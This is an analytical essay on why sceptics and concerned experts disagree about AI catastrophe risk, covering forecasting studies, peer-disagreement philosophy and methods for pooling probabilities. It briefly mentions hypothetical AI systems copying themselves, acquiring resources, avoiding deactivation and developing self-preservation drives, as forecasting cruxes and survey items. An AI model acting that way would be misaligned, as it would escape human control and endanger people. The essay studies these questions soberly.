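The table shows two worked examples from the study, chosen to be about as informative as the median participant's best crux in each group.

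| | Concerned participant | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the crux comes true | 20% | 20% |
| Credence if it does | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Credence if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Weighted average | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1% |

The event would reassure this concerned participant and worry this sceptic. For both, the more likely answer would change their credence less. Someone whose average credence across the possible answers, weighted by how likely each is, falls below their current credence expects the evidence to reassure them, and should lower their credence now.

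*Value of information* is how much a person can expect the answer to tell them about the main question. Uncertainty at a credence of *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

which is the penalty a person expects under the logarithmic scoring rule. The value of a crux is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty once the answer is in. With logarithms to base 10, the concerned participant's uncertainty falls from 0.244 to about 0.232, and the sceptic's from 0.0243 to about 0.0221. That is roughly 5% and 9% of what each would gain from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe happens.

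A dramatic event can score low on this measure if it is unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median sceptic put the chance of this at only about one in 400.

*Value of discrimination* measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people. The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. The researchers compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs. The middle pair on this question had the aliases Blake and Yael.

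| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would widen the gap between Yael and Blake to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Resolving the crux narrows the gap on average only because both think a negative finding, which would reduce it to 19.2 points, is more likely. Combining their odds gives a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. This is about one point less than now, a reduction of 5.35% on the study's logarithmic measure.

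Even this small gain depends on giving weight to Blake's forecast, because a quiet 2030 would surprise Yael but not Blake. At Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, since a consistent forecaster can't expect evidence to lower their own credence.

Very low credences also limit how much any near-term crux can be expected to shift opinion. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of moving to 1% or higher. A positive finding by METR would move the median sceptic to 1%, multiplying the odds by about ten. To reach the concerned group's 20%, the same person would then need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25. And after 2030, there would be seventy years left in which either side could turn out to be right.

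The 5% is the median across pairs, and some pairs would converge more. The same question would be expected to remove 23% of the disagreement between a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley. The question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The results vary partly because people imagine a "yes" differently. One sceptic pictured models that barely passed the test, followed by a rush to improve the safeguards.

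Several popular topics were poor cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of catastrophic risk if US growth averaged 4% a year, or if a law required tests before AI systems are released. Explosive growth did matter to the concerned group, but participants disagreed about whether it would point to higher or lower risk. Ten of the 22 participants thought the risk would be higher if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, while eight thought it would be lower, partly because such growth would suggest that people had kept very powerful AI under control.

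For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic would not move. If the median superforecaster rose to 5%, the median sceptic would move to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. Only people who trust a colleague's reasoning would take that colleague's change of mind as a sign that good evidence has appeared.

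### Longer horizons and milder harms

The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". They thought many important tasks would still need people, robots would improve slowly, and society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

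A participant suggested asking about a wider set of harms caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median answers.

| When such a harm first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
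| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies that the concerned put the chance of severe harm at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. (The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% rather than 30%, because medians of separate answers need not add up.) Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that different long-term expectations explain part of the gap.

The wider definition of harm seems to narrow the gap more than the longer horizon does. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the deadline by nine centuries reduced that to 1.3 times. The two groups have not converged on extinction. The concerned group put the chance that AI deliberately causes it by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%.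 No one has a record of forecasting over a thousand years, so similar answers at that range may reflect vagueness on both sides more than insight.

### Different starting points

The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, because institutions resist change, machines break, and people take years to adopt new tools. The concerned started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as large mammals died out on most continents when humans spread. Both groups drew on real history, and neither thought its comparison was perfect.

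They also disagreed about arguments with many steps. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiplied their probabilities. The concerned did the same with the things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. With four items at 70% each, the sceptics' method gives a 24% chance of catastrophe, and the other gives 76%. Carlsmith's six-step estimate uses the sceptics' method, although he is on the concerned side.

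A complete analysis would give the same answer whether it listed the steps to catastrophe or the conditions for survival, so the choice of format doesn't show who is right. But it is easy to leave out other routes to catastrophe when listing steps, and to overlook the chance of repairing an early failure when listing conditions.

Many sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, however they were arranged, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. On one crux, both groups saw a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had studied alignment carefully would accept some theoretical solution to it. If that happened, the median concerned participant's credence in catastrophe would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. The difference partly reflects sceptics' distrust of theory and partly how far each side trusts the experts judging the solution, whom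 the concerned side would choose.

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within a lifetime, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would continue to live safely alongside machines more intelligent than themselves. Each side could therefore wait for the other to prove its case.

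Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups seem to have fundamentally different worldviews. They base this mostly on what participants wrote and said, and they don't know why some people prefer theory and others prefer precedent. This explanation is therefore the least tested of the four, though it fits the failure to converge. Discussion gave participants few new facts, and they disagreed about what the existing ones showed.

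Differences in moral values seem to explain less of the gap. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk would be too high. The podcast study by Koçak and colleagues supports this with a larger sample of arguments. It used language models to compare over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identify root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled. About 40% of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and 11% concerned values. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements.

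LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Across all the guests, Koçak and colleagues describe the central dispute as design versus emergence, or whether AI is an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate or a process that goes beyond what they can foresee. Field's survey found a similar division.

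These percentages depend on how well the models read the transcripts. For 76% of the conclusions across all topics, the models had to supply at least one unstated premise, and speakers left values unstated more often than anything else. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support, but it asked for probabilities, which are poorly suited to revealing moral conflict. They also expect forecast disagreements to shrink as evidence accumulates. That may happen eventually, but the participants in the collaboration did not expect evidence from before 2030 to narrow their disagreement much.

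### Who took part, and who might move

Twenty-two people were too few to rank many of the cruxes reliably, and the way the researchers chose them made convergence less likely. The sceptics had already spent months debating in a tournament and kept their estimates below 1%. The concerned participants were chosen because they could present their view clearly, on recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community. A study of two groups of settled advocates can show that such groups rarely persuade each other, but not how AI researchers in general, or people with no firm view, would respond.

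The conditional forecasts were also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two escalating incidents of AI killing people would put the chance of catastrophe at 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Participants also misjudged their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but political attention was the main reason they gave for lowering them that spring. The real effect of events before 2030 could be well above or below 5%.

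All these forecasts date from 2023, when the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. AI has since solved famous ones. According to their forecasts, such a result would put the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant's at 20% instead of 24%. Three years of rapid progress may have changed how they would answer, but different expectations about what AI can do were never enough on their own to explain their disagreement.

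People who know less about the subject seem easier to persuade. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes and then took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if development went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

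| How much they knew beforehand | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry does not explain why the experts kept to theirs. But the survey measured familiarity, not open-mindedness, and the 20% of experts who became less worried were two people. The survey also recorded answers in broad bands, so a fall from 38% to 22% would not have registered.

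The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a similar 2023 survey. There was no comparison group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Confidence also rose, most of all among those who had known only a little, and they interpret this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. The rise may equally reflect the effect of a capable advocate on newcomers, and a capable sceptic might have moved them as far the other way.

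## Should learning of the disagreement move you toward the middle?

Disagreement can give you a reason to change your mind even when the other side's arguments don't persuade you. If capable people have studied the same evidence and reached a different answer, somebody has probably made a mistake, and it could be you. The participants in the adversarial collaboration hardly acted on this reasoning. They spent eight weeks learning what the other side believed and why, and finished with medians of 20% and 0.12%. Philosophers disagree about whether it is unreasonable to keep your view in this situation.

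### The restaurant bill

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four friends agree to split a restaurant bill equally. You work out in your head that each share is $43, and one of your friends gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when your answers differed, each of you was right about half the time. Neither of you is tired or drunk, and both feel as confident as usual. Christensen thinks you should now give the two answers roughly equal credence, even if $43 is correct.

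An *epistemic peer* is someone as well informed as you are and as likely to judge the question correctly. On the *equal-weight view*, you should give a peer's judgement as much weight as your own. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends this view with an example. Suppose you and a friend who is your peer judge a long series of close horse races, and whenever you disagree you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would conclude that you are the better judge. Elga calls it absurd to reach that conclusion just by counting disagreements, without learning the result of any race.

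The equal-weight view lets you dismiss some answers outright, as you could if your friend had said that each share was $450, more than the whole bill. Elga explains this by asking how likely you would have thought you were to be right, before doing the sum, if you had known that you would disagree and that your friend's answer would strike you as insane. Most people would say very likely. You lose that reason for confidence if your friend finds your answer equally insane and each of you has sometimes been right in past disputes of that kind. A sceptic who finds 20% absurd should therefore remember that many of the concerned would say the same about 0.12%.

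### Does the evidence still count?

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that equal weighting makes the evidence irrelevant once people have formed opinions about it. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one gives a hypothesis 80% and the other 20%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 30% but two people misread it as supporting 70% and 90%, the view implies that they should settle on 80% and that doing so is reasonable.

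Kelly thinks that even someone who read the evidence correctly should take other people's disagreement into account, though in earlier work he was more sympathetic to the idea that they could ignore it. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to colleagues one at a time. Each examines it carefully and wrongly declares it unsound. The mathematician should still become less certain, because people who have overlooked an error can feel just as sure as people who haven't. On Kelly's *total evidence view*, a reasonable credence depends both on the original evidence and on what other people made of it. Which matters more depends on how strong the evidence is and how many people independently disagree.

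But people often can't tell whether they are the one who reasoned well. Kelly grants that people may not notice when they misjudge the evidence, but argues that someone who sees what it supports usually has better grounds for confidence than someone who only thinks they see it. This is plausible for a proof, whose steps anyone can check. It helps less with AI catastrophe, where much of the case is theoretical and both sides think they have read it correctly. If you tell both sides to trust their own reading as long as it is sound, neither will change its view.

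Kelly also thinks you can stop treating someone as a peer if they argue badly. Suppose a classmate seems sensible at the first seminar but spends the rest of the term defending flimsy arguments and answering objections badly. You may reasonably lower your opinion of them, even if your only evidence comes from questions you disagree about. You are right to do so if the arguments really were flimsy, but not if you were too committed to your own view to see their merits.

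Standing firm is easiest to defend when you can point to the other person's error, such as a mistake in addition or probabilities that contradict each other. In most of the dispute over AI, neither side has made an error that the other could point to. For example, one person expects institutions to adapt to powerful AI in time, and another expects them to be too slow.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current credences in a claim are *common knowledge*, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the two credences, both know that the other knows them, both know that the other knows that, and so on without end. The theorem seems to show that rational people can't knowingly disagree.

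An example adapted from one of Aumann's shows why this condition matters. Someone rolls a fair four-sided die and gets a 1. Ada and Ben consider the claim that the roll was a 1 or a 4. Ada learns only whether the roll was low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Ben learns only whether it was a 4.

Ada knows that the roll was 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Ben knows that it was 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, but they still differ. Their credences are not common knowledge, because Ben can't rule out a 3. If the roll had been a 3, Ada couldn't have told whether Ben's credence was 1/3 or he was certain of a 4.

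Ben now announces his probability of 1/3, so Ada learns that the roll wasn't a 4. She replies that hers is still 1/2. If she had seen a high roll, she would now know it was a 3, and her probability would have dropped to zero. Ben can infer that the roll was low, so he moves to 1/2 as well.

A stated credence can therefore carry information even when nobody explains the reasons for it. If two people still disagree after a full exchange, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false. The proof also depends on assumptions that Aumann's statement of the theorem leaves out. According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share and that both update it in the standard Bayesian way.

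In the AI dispute, common knowledge of the credences is the condition that comes closest to holding, because the participants in the collaboration knew roughly where the other side stood. Trust in each other's reasoning is weaker. Aumann remarks that people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias. Many sceptics distrust the long theoretical arguments that persuade the concerned.

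The assumption of a common prior fails most clearly, because the two sides based their priors on different parts of history. Their final odds, 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, differ by a factor of 208. If both have seen the same evidence and agree how strongly it points to catastrophe, the whole factor comes from their starting odds, and telling each other their odds would not reduce it.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that either side is irrational. It leaves open whether reasonable people could start with such different probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Aumann cites, thought that people with exactly the same information should have the same probabilities. Kelly thinks that the same evidence can permit slightly different credences. Christensen replies that even if several ways of weighing evidence are reasonable, a wide enough gap suggests that somebody is outside the reasonable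 range. A factor of 208 is hard to explain as a permissible difference in temperament.

### Are the other side really peers?

If everyone gave equal weight to every intelligent opponent, hardly anyone could hold a firm view on politics or philosophy. Elga tries to avoid this result, using the example of Ann and Beth, two friends who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't count her as a peer on that question.

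Ann could try to judge Beth without relying on her own views about any of the related questions. Elga answers that setting aside so much of her outlook would leave Ann with no definite opinion of Beth, so the equal-weight view would not determine what she should believe.

The AI dispute is partly similar, because the two sides also disagree about institutions, theory and which parts of history are relevant. But any dogmatist can reason as Ann does. A cult member, for example, could dismiss all outsiders by saying they are wrong about the prophecy, the scriptures and the leader.

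Kelly also points out that Elga's argument against the horse-race judge seems to make Ann's conclusion depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose Ann first hears about the many moral questions on which she and Beth agree, and accepts Beth as a peer. The argument seems to forbid her to stop treating Beth as a peer merely because Beth later disagrees, so Ann has to move toward her on abortion. If Ann had heard about the disagreements first, she could have kept her own view. She ends up with the same information either way, so her conclusion should be the same.

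Elga accepts that people should listen to their opponents with an open mind and give considerable weight to those who share much of their outlook. He thinks only a small portion of disagreements about hotly disputed matters are between people this alike, but the AI dispute seems to be one of them, since the two groups in the collaboration largely agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100. A sceptic who trusts the concerned group's judgement about what AI will be able to do can't easily dismiss their judgement about what would happen next, and the same holds in reverse.

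Christensen offers a stricter test, defended at greater length in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* (2011), that a reason for discounting someone should be independent of the reasoning under dispute. "They believe AI will kill us, so their judgement is poor" fails the test. "They did badly on hundreds of earlier forecasts" would pass, and so would "they had never read the arguments". Whether either side can say such things about the other depends on their expertise and their records. If neither can, both should move some way toward the middle, because a person who can't explain why they should be the more reliable judge without relying on the disputed reasoning has little basis for near-certainty, whether their estimate is 95% or 0.1%.

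Philosophers also disagree about the equal-weight view itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson notes that since able philosophers reject it, its supporters should by their own rule be less sure of it. Christensen told the interviewer at 3:16 that he is less confident in it than he would be if all the experts agreed, though probably more confident than the view itself allows. This dispute is a reason not to apply the rule mechanically, but disagreement still matters, since Kelly's rival view usually requires some movement too.

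### Where is the middle?

Kelly's main objection doesn't apply to someone with no view of their own, who, unlike Ann or the participants in the collaboration, has no reading of the evidence to throw away. He agrees that an onlooker who knows only that two equally well-informed people give 80% and 20% can reasonably settle on 50%. An onlooker who starts to study the arguments should give more weight to their own reading as it improves.

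The example of 80% and 20% is easy because the two figures are equally far from 50%, so any even-handed rule gives the same answer. In general, "equal weight" has no obvious precise meaning, and *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) shows that several natural ways of defining it don't work. The two most common rules for *pooling*, or combining several people's probabilities into one, give very different results for the AI groups.

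| | Arithmetic mean of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| Sceptics | 0.12% | 1 to 832 |
| Calculation | (20 + 0.12) / 2 | √(4 × 832) ≈ 57.7, so 1 to 57.7 |
| Pooled probability | 10.06% | 1 / 58.7 ≈ 1.7% |

Both results are "the middle", but one is six times the other. The choice of average matters less when the forecasts are closer together. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The arithmetic mean of those forecasts is 1.7%, and the geometric mean of the odds is 1.1%.

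The arithmetic mean is correct if you think one of the two forecasters has the right probability and you have no idea which. A 50% chance that the risk is 20%, plus a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, makes 10.06%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this rule with the example of someone who would trust either of two experts, one at 10% and the other at 1%, but doesn't know which to believe. Extreme numbers make the argument even clearer. Suppose one botanist says there is a 50% chance that a mushroom is deadly, and another says one in a trillion. The geometric mean of the odds is one in a million, but few people would eat the mushroom.

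The geometric mean of the odds treats each forecast as a summary of evidence and gives a tenfold change in the odds the same weight whatever the starting odds. If the sceptics lowered their figure a hundredfold, to 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 10.06% to 10.00%, while the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. This sensitivity is useful if the sceptics know something that justifies the lower figure, but harmful if they are only guessing how small the risk is.

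The geometric rule also gives the same result whether you pool the groups' forecasts before or after updating them by Bayes' rule. Suppose everyone agrees that some new evidence is five times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The geometric mean gives 8% either way, while the arithmetic mean gives 36% if you pool first and 28% if you update first. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) raises a similar problem for Elga's approach.

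The arithmetic mean can be fixed, however, by adjusting the weights. The concerned group gave the new evidence a higher probability than the sceptics did, so seeing that evidence is a reason to trust the concerned group more. Their weight should rise from 50% to 64%, and pooling after the update then also gives 36%.

On ordinary forecasting questions, the geometric rule has a small advantage. Across about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, its average Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. But Metaculus didn't allow forecasts below 1% at the time, so we can learn little from this comparison about forecasts like 0.12%.

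The arithmetic mean seems the better starting point for these two groups. They had spent eight weeks sharing what they knew and still disagreed about which broad picture of the world to trust, so their case is close to that of two experts when you can't tell which is right. An onlooker doesn't have to trust them equally. Giving the concerned group's figure a 10% chance of being right and the sceptics' figure a 90% chance produces a weighted average of 2.1%. To reach the geometric rule's 1.7% this way, the onlooker would have to give the concerned group's figure only about an 8% chance, which isn't what most people mean by treating two sides equally.

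### When to push the answer further

Forecasters sometimes *extremise* a pooled forecast, pushing it away from 50% by raising the odds to a power greater than one. Suppose Ada and Ben both start at even odds on rain, and each sees a different clue that is four times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. Each moves to 4 to 1, or 80%, and both pooling rules also give 80%. But someone who had seen both clues would be at 16 to 1, or 94%, which is the square of the pooled odds. If Ada and Ben had seen the same clue, 80% would be correct, and squaring would count the clue twice.

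Squaring the AI groups' pooled odds of 1 to 57.7 gives about 1 to 3,300, or 0.03%, which is lower than even the sceptics' estimate. This assumes that both groups started from even odds. If they had instead started from 1 to 999 and found separate evidence, the concerned group's evidence would have multiplied the odds by about 250 and the sceptics' by 1.2. Someone with both sets of evidence would then put the risk at 23%, higher than either group's estimate. Extremising can therefore move the forecast in either direction, depending on the assumed starting point. The two groups had discussed largely the same evidence, so there is little reason to extremise.

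### A hundred people with one argument

The number of people on each side matters only to the extent that they reached their views independently. Elga points out that if 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all get the same answer and you get a different one, you should be extremely confident that they are right. He assumes that they each did the sum. If one of them did it and the other 98 copied the result, their agreement is no stronger evidence against your answer than one person's result would be.

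Suppose each of a hundred people has independent evidence that is only 1.1 times as probable if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds that AI is dangerous by 1.1^100, or almost 14,000. If all hundred are repeating one argument of that strength, it multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Partial overlap also makes additional opinions much less informative. When the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

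Kelly illustrates the problem with an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation believed in an important distinction between truths that depend on meaning alone and other truths. Most of those trained at Harvard, where the leading thinker rejected the distinction, rejected it too. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. A student who accepts a teacher's view may well be right, but the student's opinion adds little evidence beyond the teacher's.

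Both sides of the AI dispute face this problem. Many people who are concerned about AI learned the case from the same few writers, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament debated the subject with each other before giving their final answers. A long list of signatures or a large survey can therefore provide much less evidence than it appears to. It still provides some evidence, because a person who has examined an argument carefully and found no flaw has tested it, as the mathematician's colleagues tested the proof. People who do this can show that an argument is better or worse than it looked, even though they bring no new facts about AI.

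### Your impression and what you act on

You can take other people's judgement seriously without coming to see the question their way. Christensen imagines a doctor who favours diagnosis A over B by 65% to 35%, while a colleague with the same information favours B by the same margin. The doctor knows from long experience that the colleague is slightly more reliable, so he should treat the patient for B, even though his own reasoning still points to A. His *impression* is what he would conclude from his own reasoning alone, and his *all-things-considered belief* is what he acts on after taking the colleague's judgement into account.

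Forecasters who report only their all-things-considered beliefs can mislead everyone who hears them. Suppose three people have impressions of 20%, 2% and 2%, and speak in turn. The first says 20%. The second averages this with her own 2% and says 11%. The third averages both figures with his own 2% and also says 11%. His answer is higher than the 8% average of the three impressions because it counts the first speaker's opinion twice. A newcomer would think that two people had independently arrived at 11%. Anyone who collects p(doom) estimates should therefore ask for impressions and pool them afterwards.

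Keeping your own impression separate from the estimate you act on also protects research. Christensen suggests that knowledge may advance best when people defend a variety of answers, and that they may do this better if they are more confident than the evidence warrants, though he still considers the extra confidence irrational. An AI researcher whose impression is 40% can spend a career developing the argument behind it and still use a much lower figure when advising a government.

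## Whose opinion counts as expert, and for how much?

Anyone who wants to average the experts' estimates must first decide whose to include and how much weight to give each. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the general difficulty the novice/two-experts problem, in which two people who both claim expertise contradict each other and the listener knows too little about the subject to judge between them directly.

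Goldman uses "expert" in two senses. A strong expert holds an unusually large number of true beliefs about a field's main questions and can work out answers to new ones. A weak expert knows the evidence and what the leading people in the field think of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, are both at least weak experts on its dangers. They can't both be largely right about those dangers, and a novice is trying to find out which man is the strong expert.

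Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records. He thinks track records may be the best, because a novice can later check a prediction that only a specialist could make, such as the date of an eclipse. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and whether accuracy on other questions can substitute for one is a separate issue.

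### Arguments, numbers and credentials

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises but can follow a debate between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that a quick, polished reply may only show practice at debating.

In the AI dispute, each side says the other has failed this test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, complain that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on extinction relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the book's website, complains that some eminent scientists dismiss the danger without offering much of a counterargument. The adversarial collaboration would not have helped a novice choose between the sides, since neither persuaded the other.

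Counting heads looks easier. In a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two leading AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, according to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Goldman works out when a second expert's agreement adds anything to the first's. If X and Y both believe a claim, the likelihood ratio of their joint belief is the product of two factors:

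(chance that X believes it if true ÷ chance that X believes it if false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if false)

If Y would follow X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. If Y would follow X 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Y's agreement can count as evidence even if Y learned the argument from X, as long as Y would sometimes have caught a mistake in it.

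In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions does not always hold. It might fail, for example, because followers choose their leaders. If a good judge of scientists decides to trust Hinton over LeCun, that choice is some evidence about Hinton, even if the judge then copies everything Hinton says.

In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) answers the suspicion that such warnings are company hype by saying that mathematicians can see the speed for themselves. That is a good answer, because they have watched AI advance in a subject where they can judge the results. But they are independent witnesses only to the speed, and have no special knowledge of whether a very capable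 system would turn against people.

Credentials have the same limitation. Goldman treats a degree as a record that earlier experts judged someone competent in a field's methods, and no university tests people on human extinction by AI. A credential in a neighbouring field is useful only for the claims it covers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of extinction forecasts, applies this to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic started the public argument. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he defends Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee. After about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, Coxon can presumably report what many people there think. Marcus considers some of Coxon's other claims speculative or outside his expertise.

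### Who knows what about each step

The table is a rough guide to which groups know most about each of the four steps in the case for concern: AI becomes very capable, its aims diverge from ours, it is able to overpower people, and society fails to respond.

| Group | What its members know best | Where they have little advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How AI systems learn and how fast they improve (first step) | How governments and firms would respond |
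| Alignment researchers | How systems come to pursue unintended aims (second step) | How anyone gains and keeps power over a society |
| Economists | Incentives to build AI, and how fast firms adopt it (first and fourth steps) | What aims a system would have |
| Generalist forecasters | How often predicted upheavals fail to happen (mostly the fourth step) | Technical detail, and events without precedent |
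| Company leaders | Unreleased systems, budgets and plans (first step) | Whether their own safeguards would hold |

None of these groups specialises in the third step. People who study warfare, pandemics or computer security come closest, but each knows only some of the ways a machine might overpower humanity. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue that the history of technology suggests the greatest danger comes from the people who control a technology. If they are right, historians and political scientists belong on the list too.

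Most of what goes into anyone's p(doom) is therefore a layperson's opinion. Suppose a machine-learning researcher gives the first step 90%, based on knowledge of the field, and guesses 50%, 30% and 20% for the others. The product is 2.7%. With guesses of 70%, 50% and 40%, it would be 12.6%. That would move the researcher from one side of the debate to the other, even though the only figure based on expertise stayed the same.

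Multiplying each group's answer about its own step would require the groups to agree first on a description of the AI, because each answer assumes that the earlier steps have happened. An economist who says that institutions would respond in time may be imagining a clever chatbot, while the machine-learning researcher has in mind something that outperforms every scientist alive.

Deciding when a risk is small enough to ignore takes another kind of competence. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), the philosopher Huw Price states a rule from ordinary safety work: the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He finds that well-qualified commentators on AI overlook this rule, and someone who does so can correctly judge a disaster unlikely but wrongly conclude that it is negligible.

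### Do the people who know most worry most?

Severin Field's 2025 survey comes closest to measuring whether knowledge and concern go together. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds described themselves as academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for four of the statements.

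| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The three groups differ little on the last statement, although it is central to the case for concern. They differ far more on whether people could switch off such a system. The safety column deserves caution. All nine of its averages are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

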